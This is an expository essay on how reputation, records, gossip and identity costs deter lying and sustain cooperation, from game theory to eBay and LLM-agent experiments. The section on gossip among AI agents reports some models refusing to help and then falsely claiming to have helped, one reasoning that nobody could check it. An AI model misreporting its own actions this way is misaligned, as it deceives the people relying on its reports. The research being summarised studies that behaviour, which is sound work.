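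A good mechanic replaces half the engines he sees, so a run of replacements makes motorists suspect that he is crooked. They put the chance at 67% after three in a row and at 80% after four, when they stop coming. A good mechanic who has replaced three engines therefore has a strong reason to give the next car a tune-up even if it needs a new engine, because a tune-up proves that he isn't crooked. Motorists foresee this and refuse to come after three replacements. A good mechanic then avoids the third replacement for the same reason, so motorists stay away after two. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first customer, and if the mechanic is patient enough, nobody hires him.

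The collapse happens only if each customer comes once. A motorist who visits once won't accept an expected loss to find out whether the mechanic is honest, but a taxi fleet owner might, because he or she will use the answer many times. Ely and Välimäki show that the parties can avoid such losses when they all have long-run objectives. So negotiators who deal with the same counterpart repeatedly are better protected than those who face a stream of strangers.

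Having motorists forget the past is a poorer remedy. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* finds that when motorists see only a fixed number of recent periods, the mechanic's business still fails if that number is large. If it is small, the business survives, but only because motorists never learn enough to change their decisions.

### Honest with each other, dishonest with outsiders

The prospect of meeting again can also help parties keep up a shared lie. Suppose a buyer asks the same two sellers to quote for every job. Each has a cost of 40, but the buyer believes it may be 60. If the sellers competed, they would drive the price down to about 40. Instead, both claim costs of 60 and take turns winning at 80, while the other quotes more.

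The seller whose turn it is to lose could quote 79 and take the job, for a gain of 39. The other would see this as soon as the buyer announced the winner, and could compete on every later job. The cheat would then lose 40 on the next job and on every second job after that, a loss worth 40δ/(1 − δ²) today. Each seller therefore keeps its word to the other if δ is at least about 0.62. The deterrence condition is then met, but it protects a promise to deceive the buyer.

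The firms that restrict output in Green and Porter's model rely on the same mechanism, and two negotiators who act for others might too. A purchasing agent and a salesperson who deal with each other every week may have more to gain from mutual favours than from serving their employers, who never meet.

A buyer that suspects collusion can pay a seller to expose it. With δ at 0.9, continued collusion is worth 189 to the seller whose turn it is to lose, so the buyer would have to offer about 150 on top of what that seller could earn by undercutting. Rotating the sellers is cheaper. If the same two meet only on every fifth job, the weight of their next meeting falls to 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and each earns more by undercutting the other.

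But rotation also means each seller deals with the buyer only on every fifth job. The resulting δ of 0.59 is too low to keep a seller in the original example honest when one lie in five is discovered, unless the sellers and buyers it meets in between hear what it did.

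## Records and word of mouth among strangers

With δ at 0.9 per job, a seller that works for the same buyer on every fifth job values that buyer's future jobs at about 1.4 jobs today, and its future jobs for other buyers at another 7.6. If those other buyers also stay away once they hear of a lie, the seller has far more to lose. Write h for the chance that each of them hears of an exposed lie. With one lie in five exposed, 10 to gain from the lie and 25 to lose on each job, the seller stays honest if

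10 ≤ 0.2 × 25 × (1.44 + 7.56h),

which holds when h is at least 0.07. So the gossip doesn't have to be very good. It is enough if one buyer in fourteen hears.

The buyers who hear of the lie have lost nothing by it, but they may still refuse to deal, either because they expect the seller to lie to them too or because they make a rule of refusing anyone who has lied to others. Game theorists use the term indirect reciprocity for treating an agent according to how it treated others. Tit-for-tat is a form of direct reciprocity, because it responds only to what the other party did to oneself. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* distinguishes the two by whose memory they draw on, the individual's for direct reciprocity and the group's for indirect reciprocity.

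### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998) introduced the best-known model of indirect reciprocity in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*. Players meet in random pairs, and one can help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount, b. Each player has an image score, which starts at 0, rises by one each time they help and falls by one each time they refuse. Each player's strategy is a number, k, and they help anyone whose score is at least k. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common in the next generation.

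In one simulation, 100 players had an average of 2.5 encounters each per generation, so they almost never met the same partner twice. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. After 166 generations, every player followed the strategy k = 0, which was to help anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused.

In that simulation, every player knew every other player's score. Nowak and Sigmund also used a simpler model to work out how often players must know a partner's record for cooperation to last. In this model, some players never help, and the rest help a partner unless they know that player refused last time. If a is the chance of knowing a partner's record, cooperation can last only if a exceeds c/b, which is 0.1 with the numbers above. The average number of rounds must also exceed (ab + c)/(ab − c), which is about 1.2 if everyone knows every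 record and 3 if a is 0.2.

Reputation is less effective at sustaining cooperation in larger groups. When about ten onlookers saw each encounter, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100, although the larger groups had proportionally more encounters. A liar in a large market can likewise keep finding partners who haven't heard about the earlier lies.

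Cooperation also tends to rise and fall in these simulations. When nearly everyone helps, players who help regardless of the score do as well as those who check it, and the number of unconditional helpers can grow by chance. Once there are enough of them, players who never help can exploit them and take over, until players who check scores drive out the non-helpers again. Traders in a market where nobody has lied for years could lose the habit of checking in the same way.

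### When refusing a liar looks like a fault

Image scoring has a serious flaw as a deterrent, because a player who refuses to help someone with a bad record loses a point, just as if the refusal had been selfish. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, contrasts image scoring with Sugden's older rule, standing. Under standing, a player loses a good name only by refusing to help someone who has one.

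| Decision | Image scoring | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses B, who has a clean record | A loses a point | A loses its good standing |
| C refuses A because of what A did to B | C loses a point | C keeps its good standing |
| D refuses C | D loses a point | D loses its good standing |

A buyer that walks away from a known liar may look to others in the market like one that wastes sellers' time. If the buyer loses later deals as a result, it has a reason to trade with the liar anyway, which weakens the deterrent against lying.

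Standing removes the problem only if others know why C refused. To judge C, an observer has to know how A treated B, and perhaps how B behaved before that. If observers have a 0.8 probability of knowing about each past decision, they know about all three decisions in such a chain only about half the time. An image score is a running total, so it hardly changes if a few encounters are missing.

People seem to use image scoring, the cruder rule. Milinski describes an experiment in which 23 groups of six people each played with a seventh who, on secret instructions, always refused to help. The others punished players who refused this person almost as often as expected under image scoring, whereas players using standing would not have punished them for it. The refusers seem to have expected the punishment, since they compensated by being more generous to everyone else. Giving players extra information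 about whom their partners had refused made no obvious difference.

There is still no agreed solution. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, propose a rule they call "staying", under which an agent's image does not change because of how it treats someone with a bad image. Where agents can talk, a simpler remedy is to publish the reason along with the refusal, but strangers then have to believe the reason too.

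People respond to records, whatever rule they use. In an experiment by Wedekind and Milinski, Swiss students could pay 2 francs to give another student 4, knowing that the recipient could never repay them. In seven of eight groups, the students who received money had better records of giving than those who received none. In another experiment that Milinski reviews, groups alternated between this game and one in which they paid into a common fund, and contributions to the fund stayed high. Contributions collapsed when the experimenters announced that only rounds of the fund game remained. The players had apparently been contributing to protect a reputation that they could use in the giving game.

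### Merchants who wrote to each other

The most famous historical case is that of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survived in the storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo. A merchant shipped goods to an agent in another port, who sold them and reported the price. The merchant hadn't seen the sale, so the agent could report a lower price and keep the difference.

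Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the traders he studied used word of mouth to deter their agents from cheating. They hired agents from within the group, shared news of agents' conduct in their letters, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member until he made amends. Around 1055, for example, traders accused Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, of embezzlement. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him, and he complained bitterly about it in a letter.

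In Greif's explanation, each merchant also has a selfish reason to join the boycott. An agent stays honest if the pay he expects from future work is worth more than what he could steal today. Suppose he could steal 10, is sure to be caught, and has a δ of 0.9 per job. If all the merchants will hire him, each job has to pay him only 1.1 more than he could earn elsewhere. If four in five shun him, he gets only every fifth job, and the merchant who still hires him must pay 6.9 extra to keep him honest. A merchant who expects the others to boycott a cheat therefore does better to hire somebody else. On Greif's account, a merchant could also withhold money from a known cheat without losing his own good name, as under the standing rule.

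Historians dispute how much of this happened. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) argued in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* that none of Greif's examples shows that a closed coalition existed, and that the traders used courts and formal contracts to enforce their agreements. Greif replied the same year, defending his reading of the letters and the limited role he gave the courts. The case is good evidence that merchants wrote to each other about who could be trusted and acted on what they read, but much weaker evidence that gossip could have kept agents honest without courts.

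### Lawyers who vouch for their clients

Each party to a lawsuit can hand over the relevant documents promptly or hide and delay them. Both save money if both are open, but each gains by hiding things from an open opponent, so the lawsuit resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Most opposing parties will never face each other in court again, so they have little reason to be open. *Disputing Through Agents* (Gilson and Mnookin, 1994) points out that the parties' lawyers, however, may well meet again.

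Suppose some lawyers are known for being open and will resign rather than help a client hide evidence. Hiring one shows the other side that the client means to cooperate. If the client later changes course, the lawyer's resignation warns the other side. Clients who don't expect to deal with each other again can thus rely on their lawyers' need to protect their reputations for future cases.

This works only if the lawyer's reputation is worth more than anything one client could offer the lawyer to damage it. Gilson and Mnookin thought conditions were most favourable in family law, where specialists in the same area often face each other and no single client provides much of a lawyer's income. A large firm that depends on a few corporate clients is in a much weaker position to refuse them. A lawyer can also vouch only for what he or she knows, so a client can lie to both lawyers without putting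 either one's reputation at risk.

Some evidence supports the argument. Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, found that people in a laboratory version of the game cooperated more when they could choose agents committed to cooperating. Johnston and Waldfogel (2002), in *Does Repeat Play Elicit Cooperation?*, found that federal civil cases ended sooner, and were more likely to settle, when the opposing lawyers had met in earlier cases. Quick settlements don't prove honesty, though, because two lawyers who know each other well might also settle early to suit themselves, at their clients' expense.

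### Turning a record into a number

Strangers on an online marketplace can't write to each other about every seller, so the marketplace usually condenses each record into a score. In *The Beta Reputation System* (2002), Jøsang and Ismail proposed a simple formula for this:

score = (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2),

where "good" and "bad" are the numbers of deals that went well and badly. The formula gives the average of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible rate of honesty is, given the record. It assumes that before the first deal every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so a complete newcomer scores 0.50.

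| Record so far | Score | Score after one exposed lie |
|---|---|---|
| No deals | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 good deals | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 8 good deals | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 98 good deals | 0.99 | 0.98 |

One lie lowers the score of a newcomer with two good deals by 0.15, but it lowers the score of an established seller with 98 good deals by only 0.01. For a seller with n good deals and no bad ones, the drop is (n + 1)/((n + 2)(n + 3)), or roughly 1/n when the record is long. The established seller could lie ten times in a row and still score 0.90, the same as an honest seller with eight deals.

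In the market with 20 honest sellers in 100, by contrast, a single proven lie reduced the buyer's belief to zero because honest sellers never lied. The beta formula assumes that every seller goes wrong at some fixed rate, so one bad deal among a hundred looks like an accident. That may be right for late deliveries, but it is dangerous for deliberate lies, because a calculating seller can save them for the largest deals. Yang and colleagues made their penalty heavier for trusted merchants, whereas the beta score penalises them least.

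A partial remedy is to discount old evidence. Suppose the marketplace multiplies all earlier counts by 0.9 whenever it adds a new deal. However long a seller stays honest, its count of good deals never exceeds 10, so its score levels off at about 0.92. One lie then lowers the score to 0.83, eight times the drop for the seller with 98 good deals and no discounting. But the lie is discounted too, and after seven more honest deals the seller has regained about half of what it lost. Heavier discounting therefore makes a lie hurt an established seller more, but also lets the seller recover sooner. It also discards evidence that would help buyers tell a 99% honest seller from a 90% honest one.

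### False and fearful ratings

The formula treats every rating as honest. Ten invented good ratings raise a newcomer's score from 0.50 to 0.92, and five invented complaints from a rival lower the score of an honest seller with 20 good deals from 0.95 to 0.78. The marketplace can accept ratings only from people who have paid for something, so that each false rating costs at least a fee, and it can give less weight to raters with poor scores of their own, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest. It can also ignore ratings that differ greatly from the rest, but this works only while most raters are honest.

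Honest people may also keep quiet. On eBay's early system, buyers and sellers rated each other, and a buyer who complained risked a complaint in return. Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) found in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* that buyers left a comment after only about half of sales, and that 0.6% of those comments were negative. Some of this may reflect good service, but a deceived buyer who says nothing doesn't warn the next one. If buyers discover one lie in five and report half of the lies they discover, strangers learn of only one in ten. In the running example, a seller concerned only with what strangers hear then needs a δ of at least 0.80, instead of 0.67, to stay honest.

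In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers, so buyers could leave a negative rating without risking one in return. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, found that buyers became noticeably more satisfied afterwards, while sellers were no more likely to leave the site. They concluded that existing sellers had started to behave better. This is some of the best evidence that a record can deter bad conduct as well as expose it.

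### The price of a good name on eBay

A record deters a seller only if buyers pay more, or buy more, because of it. Ordinary sales data can't easily show this, because sellers with good records may also write better descriptions or offer better goods. *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports a controlled experiment that avoided this problem. An established dealer in vintage postcards sold matched lots with the same service, some under his usual name and some under new names he created for the experiment.

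Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when the dealer used his established name. In a smaller experiment with new names, one or two negative ratings made no difference to what buyers would pay.

If a premium of 8.1% applied to the running example, where an honest seller's average price is 75, it would be worth about 6 a job. A seller that stood to lose the whole premium would need a δ of at least 0.62 to stay honest if every lie were discovered, and 0.89 if one in five were. The thresholds were 0.29 and 0.67 for a seller that stood to lose every job. A single complaint would not normally wipe out a long record, so the real deterrent is probably weaker. Postcards are cheap, though, and buyers might care more about a seller's reputation when more money is at stake.

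### Visible records among AI agents

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether records make LLM agents cooperate, and compared records with other arrangements. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, all now behind the leading models. Each was told to maximise its own points. Where partners were fixed, the models played in every possible combination.

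They played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

With a fixed partner, the agents saw the last three rounds and knew there was an 80% chance of another round. When partners changed, the chance was the same, but each agent saw its new partner's last three rounds. A fuller record also showed what that partner's earlier partners had done in their own games. In two other arrangements, agents could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew, or sign a contract that tied payments to each player's actions. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts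 themselves and voted on them.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what everyone earns if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Same partner | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Changing partners, simple record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
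| Changing partners, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

A low chance of future rounds can't explain why records did so poorly. If one defection ends cooperation for good, the threshold for δ, the chance of another round, is 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, 0.25 in the traveler's dilemma and 0.63 in the trust game, all below the δ of 0.8. Records failed most completely in the traveler's dilemma, which has the lowest threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma with simple records, the agents cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the deterrence condition predicts.

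The fuller record should have helped, because it lets an agent tell a partner who defected against a cheater from one who cheated. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories badly, and cite Milinski's finding that people also prefer simple rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting the fuller record from three rounds to two raised payoffs from 0.36 to 0.54, but lengthening it to four also raised them slightly. They also suggest that a few uncooperative agents can make outcomes worse for everyone when partners keep changing.

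The agents defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had just defected, as an effective deterrent requires. A more basic problem is that they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so an agent that expects this has little reason to build a good record.

CoopEval measures cooperation rather than lying. Its agents made no claims about private information, and the records were always accurate and complete. The mediators and contracts worked by changing what each player would earn in the current game, much like the stakes that sellers put up in TruthMarketTwin. A contract could not stop a seller from misstating its costs unless someone could check them.

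### Gossip among AI agents

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the accurate record with gossip. Nine agents met in pairs, and no pair met twice. In each pair, one agent could give up 1 unit so that the other received 5. The recipient then posted a public message about what had happened, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism, and was free to lie. Under the stated rules, the game would continue indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.99.

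In a separate version, the donors could also post their own account of what they had done. Of these experiments, this version comes closest to measuring whether a reputation keeps agents truthful. The table shows how often donors helped and how often their accounts were true, in percent.

| Model | Helped, no gossip | Helped, gossip | Helped, gossip and own accounts | True accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
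| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 92 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0 | 94 | 73 | 88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 15 | 15 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 | 22 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 71 | 90 |

Gossip alone made every model more helpful. For some models, helping clearly depended on how much the future mattered. In theory, helping can be an equilibrium only if δ is at least 1/5, the cost of help divided by its benefit. DeepSeek's reasoning version never helped when δ was 0.1, but helped 80% of the time at 0.5 and always at 0.99. It also never helped when the last round was known in advance. GPT-4o mini helped almost every time in all these conditions, so its results are weak evidence about deterrence.

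Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation when donors can misreport their own actions. That is true of five of the models, but the other three largely stopped helping and often lied about it, although the recipients could still contradict them. Llama's accounts were true only as often as it helped, as one would expect if it always claimed to have helped. In one example, Qwen reasoned that nobody had a record yet in the first round, so others would not know whose account to believe. It refused to help and said that it had.

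The agents coped better with false gossip from outsiders. When two attackers never helped anyone, praised each other and smeared the rest, most models still earned more than the attackers. These models seem to have compared the messages with their own experience.

Gossip also deterred cheating in a small market with six sellers and six buyers, where sellers could save money by supplying poor goods. With DeepSeek's reasoning version, the share of high-quality goods rose from 11% to 99%, and the share of the time buyers chose the more expensive customised product rose from 8% to 95%. With Kimi K2, the share of high-quality goods rose from 26% to 99%, but buyers chose the customised product only 38% of the time, so sellers gained much less from being honest.

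The instructions accounted for some of the helping in these experiments. They told agents that messages might affect how others treated them, and explained how to look for an equilibrium. Without that explanation, the two most reliable models still always helped, but Llama's rate of helping fell from 94% to 58%.

### Reputation in a game of deception

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), five GPT-5.1 agents played 50 games of Avalon, a game that requires deception. Three loyal players try to complete missions, and two secret traitors try to sabotage them. After each game, the agents learned who the traitors had been and wrote notes on each other, which they kept for later games.

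Ellawela counted the favourable words in these notes over the first 20 games. In the next 30, the two agents with the most praise won 46% more places on mission teams than the two with the least, or 38% more excluding the times they picked themselves. But the game assigned roles at random each time, so past loyalty was no evidence of present loyalty. Some of the agents noticed this, and one warned that relying on past games "can be a trap" if a trusted player had since become a traitor. The comparison also covers only four agents, whose names never changed, so a habit of picking certain names could explain part of the difference.

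A traitor can gain trust within a game by letting early missions succeed and sabotaging a later one. Traitors did this in 9 of 12 five-player games when the agents had more time to reason, and in 27 of 76 others with little reasoning. Ettinger and Jehiel's informants used the same tactic, telling the truth until a lie was worth most. Memory may still have helped the loyal side. Across groups of five to ten players, traitors won 40 of 60 games when agents remembered earlier games and 48 of 60 when they did not, though this difference is small enough to be chance.

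## Anonymous agents and new identities

Gossip and ratings deter a liar only if others connect the agent they meet with the lie they have heard about. That connection can fail in three ways, and people call all three anonymity. Partners may be unable to recognise each other, buyers may not share their records, or agents may be able to change their names without penalty.

Suppose that a hundred buyers are equally likely to offer the seller its next job, and that any buyer who knows the seller has lied refuses to deal with it. An honest seller averages 25 per job. The fallback p after an exposed lie is as follows.

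| Kind of anonymity | What happens after an exposed lie | p |
|---|---|---|
| Partners cannot recognise each other | The deceived buyer deals with the liar again without knowing it | 25 |
| Buyers do not share records | One buyer stays away and the other 99 do not | 24.75 |
| Names are free to replace | The liar returns as a newcomer, and buyers trust newcomers | 25 |

When p equals v, a seller loses nothing if its lies are exposed, so it won't stay honest however much it values future deals. When buyers don't share their records, an exposed seller loses 0.25 per job. To stay honest, it must then expect 40 further deals if every lie is discovered, or 200 if one in five is. With more buyers, p gets even closer to v.

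Word of mouth lets buyers share their records of sellers, but if sellers can change their names, buyers may end up warning each other about names no longer in use.

### Punishing everyone for one lie

When agents can't recognise each other, a victim can't single out the agent that cheated it, but it can retaliate against whoever it meets next. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that this can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, even when each player knows only its own experience. Each player cooperates until somebody defects against it, and then defects against everyone for good. Defection spreads from victim to victim and eventually reaches the player who started it.

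In a game with four players who pair off at random each round, two cooperators earn 25 each, two defectors earn 10 each, and a lone defector earns 30 while its victim earns 5. In the first round, A defects against B, so both will defect from then on. In the second round, A and B have a one-in-three chance of meeting again, in which case the distrust doesn't spread. Otherwise they meet the other two players, and all four defect from the third round. The chance that distrust has reached everyone is 67% after two rounds, 89% after three and 96% after four.

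A gains 5 in the first round and another 5 whenever it meets someone who still cooperates, but once the distrust has spread it earns 15 less in every round, so defecting is unprofitable if δ is at least 0.44. If everyone could see the first defection and respond immediately, the threshold would be 0.25. Being unable to recognise a cheat therefore weakens the deterrent here but does not remove it.

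Distrust also spreads quickly in larger populations, because the number of distrustful players nearly doubles each round at first. It takes about ten rounds to reach more than half of 1,000 players. The harder problem is persuading the first victim to retaliate. In a large population, the victim knows that almost everyone else is still cooperating and that retaliating would help destroy an arrangement that benefits it. It may do better to accept the loss and keep cooperating. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, a set of notes on these models, points out that Kandori's result requires a large loss from cooperating with a defector, and that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

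Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) shows how victims can be made willing to retaliate even though retaliation spreads distrust. After each round, the players see a public random number, and for some values they all forgive past defections and return to cooperating. Retaliation then does less lasting damage, because an amnesty will end the distrust. The players can set the chance of an amnesty so that each is only just willing to cooperate when nobody has defected yet. Once somebody has defected, others are spreading distrust anyway, so one more defector makes less difference and the victim prefers to retaliate.

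Very patient players don't need the random number. They could, for example, divide the rounds into ten separate games, each made up of every tenth round, so that a defection in round 3 affects only rounds 13, 23 and so on. Because the next affected round is further away, a victim is less inclined to keep cooperating for the sake of the future.

Errors are a greater threat. Under Kandori's rule, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. If each player makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, a group of 14 can expect a mistake about every seven rounds. Ellison's amnesties make cooperation robust to a little noise, but 1,000 players with the same error rate would make about ten mistakes a round, so distrust would start again immediately after each amnesty. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* notes that the classic models leave out noise, and finds that community enforcement is efficient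 for low-stakes relationships.

The scheme also works poorly for buying and selling. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma always brings an immediate gain, but a buyer who refuses to trade may gain nothing. In the running example, a buyer who has caught one seller lying would have to turn away the next one, who is almost certainly honest, and give up an average of 25. Pei explains that this is why simple contagion can't sustain honest trade.

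Deb and González-Díaz (2019) prove in *Enforcing social norms* that large communities of patient traders could stay honest without recognising each other. In their construction, sellers deliver good quality for a long time, then poor quality for a long spell in which buyers trust them anyway, and then good quality permanently. A buyer who is cheated in the opening phase keeps trusting until the poor-quality phase begins, and then starts refusing sellers. By then it expects distrust to have spread widely, and it loses nothing by refusing a seller who is going to deliver poor quality. It is hard to imagine strangers agreeing on such an elaborate arrangement.

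### Anonymous partners in the laboratory

*Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future* (Camera and Casari, 2009) tested versions of the four-player game above on 160 students. The versions differed in what players could see and how they could punish. After every round there was a 95% chance of another, so full cooperation could be an equilibrium in every version.

| What players could see or do | Cooperation |
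|---|---|
| See only their own encounters | 59.5% |
| See everyone's actions, without names | 58.6% |
| See their own encounters, and pay 5 to take 10 from a partner | 74.2% |
| See everyone's past actions, with an identifying number for each player | 81.5% |

Publishing the actions without names made no difference, even though it should have made cooperation easier by letting the whole group respond to a defection at once. When players could identify each other, they mostly punished those who had cheated them personally and tended to disregard how a partner had treated others. People seem reluctant to punish the innocent, which community-wide punishment requires. The option to pay to fine another player helped, although in theory it should have been irrelevant. Players who fined a cheat cooperated in the next round 76% of the time, compared with 47% for those who did not, so the fine seems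 to have served as a substitute for punishing everybody.

Cooperation fell to 23.6% when Camera and Casari put 14 people in a group. Duffy and Ochs found even less in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (2008). In their groups of 14, randomly matched strangers cooperated about 7.5% of the time and fixed partners more than half of the time, although cooperation could be an equilibrium either way. When groups who had learned to cooperate with fixed partners switched to random ones, cooperation collapsed at once. Groups of six did no better than groups of 14, so group size can't fully explain the difference between the two studies. Duffy and Ochs also offered a smaller reward for cooperating and a lower chance of another round.

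In both experiments, a victim always knew that its partner had defected. A buyer who never discovers a lie does not spread distrust, so this kind of punishment should be even less effective against lies.

### Why newcomers pay when names are free

Suppose everyone can look up what each name has done, but any player can freely take a new name. A player with a bad record can then drop its name and return under a new one, which economists and computer scientists call whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* how much cooperation can survive whitewashing.

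In their model, players meet at random for a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing, while a lone defector earns 2 and its victim loses 1. In every round, newcomers replace some of the players. If names are permanent, players can trust newcomers, punish each defector for one round and lose almost nothing. But when players can change their names freely, a defector escapes punishment by returning in the next round as a newcomer.

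The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection, but then a single mistake, or one malicious member, would end cooperation for everyone. A more robust arrangement puts newcomers at a disadvantage. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes defects. Newcomers accept this because they will soon be established themselves, and a cheat who changes its name has to start again as a newcomer. If a tenth of the players are new in each round, established players need to defect in about 58% of these meetings to deter cheating, and average earnings fall from 1 to 0.95.

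Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one in which established players exploit newcomers. Established players have to earn enough more than newcomers to make changing names unattractive. Compared with mutual cooperation, exploitation leaves the newcomer 2 worse off and the established player 1 better off, which opens a gap of 3 while lowering their combined payoff by only 1. If both defected, their combined payoff would fall by 2 and no gap would open. Honest newcomers are exploited too, because nobody can tell them from cheats returning under new names.

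Online traders already put newcomers at a disadvantage in the 1990s. When two strangers agreed to swap cards for the game Magic, the one without an established reputation had to send their card first. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship immediately to an established buyer.

### What a new name has to cost

A market can instead charge openly for names. If buyers discover a lie with probability q, the liar has to pay the fee F before its next deal, so lying doesn't pay if

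g ≤ qδF, or F ≥ g/(qδ).

When g is 10, q is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, the fee for a new name must be at least 22.2, which is close to the 25 an honest seller earns in an average deal. The fee must be higher when lies are harder to discover.

| Share of lies found out | Lowest fee that deters | Honest jobs needed to earn it back |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.1 | 1 |
| Half | 22.2 | 1 |
| One in five | 55.6 | 3 |
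| One in ten | 111.1 | 6 |
| One in twenty | 222.2 | 21 |

The fee keeps out honest sellers who expect only a few jobs. If only one lie in twenty-five is discovered, the fee would have to be 278, more than the 250 that an honest seller expects to earn over the whole series, so nobody would join. A fee can therefore deter no more lying than permanent exclusion could if names were fixed. The fee also has to be high enough to deter the most profitable lie it is meant to prevent. If a seller can gain 100 by lying on one big job, the fee has to be 222 even when half of all lies are discovered, and newcomers who only ever do small jobs would have to pay it too.

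Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may exclude poor but honest members. The market could share the fees among existing members, so that those who stay for an average time get their money back, but people who expect to leave early would still lose money. Members might also stay after losing interest, just to collect the payments. A refundable deposit would cost cheats more than honest members, but somebody would have to decide who forfeits it.

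In practice, people may not distrust newcomers enough. Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, ran a laboratory market in which each buyer could send a seller up to 10 units. The experimenter tripled the amount, the seller decided how much to return, and the buyer rated the seller. New participants joined during the experiment. Sellers could erase their ratings and appear as newcomers in some sessions but not in others, and further sessions had no ratings.

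| Sellers' ratings | Average amount buyers sent | Buyers' average return |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 7.04 | 61% |
| Erasable | 6.00 | 36% |
| None | 5.16 | 16% |

Buyers trusted newcomers less when sellers could erase their ratings, but not by enough to discourage sellers from changing names. They sent an average of 4.88 to a seller with a new name and 3.29 to one with one more bad rating than good ones. In response, 86% of sellers whose ratings had fallen to that level changed their names. Sellers who exploited buyers earned more than those who shared fairly when ratings could be erased, but not when ratings were permanent. Erasable ratings may still have been better than none, although the evidence for that is weaker. With eight sessions of each kind, the statistical support for some of these differences is modest.

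### One name for each person

People could trust newcomers if they knew the newcomers were new. Friedman and Resnick therefore propose that an intermediary issue each person only one special name per market. Members could still use ordinary names, but others would distrust those who did, so taking the special name amounts to a promise not to come back under another.

The intermediary doesn't have to learn which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the method with an envelope. A woman types her chosen name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real signature. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which she can then show to other members. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature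 does the same electronically. She should wait before using the name, because otherwise the intermediary could guess that it belongs to the person who just applied.

Someone could still obtain several names by borrowing other people's real identities. Besides escaping a bad record, an agent with several names can use one for honest deals and another for lies, praise itself under false names, or pretend to compete with itself. The two colluding sellers who took turns winning at 80 had to trust each other to keep quoting high prices, but a single seller with two names could run the same scheme without trusting anyone else.

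A seller can also weaken an ordinary boycott by spreading its business over several names. Suppose a seller earns its 25 a job evenly under five names, and half of its lies are discovered. If it loses only the business of one name when a lie is exposed, v − p falls from 25 to 5, and the threshold for δ rises from 0.44 to 0.80. The seller loses even less if customers of the abandoned name move to one of the other four. Using several names weakens an entry fee less, because the seller has to pay the fee for each name.

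### Who carries an AI agent's reputation

A person who changes names keeps the same character and memories, but it is less clear what an AI agent's name should refer to. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance", roughly one user's chat session with a system. It also notes that a record of past incidents could cover one instance, one user, one version of a system or all its versions. Which of these the record covers largely determines whether it can deter deception.

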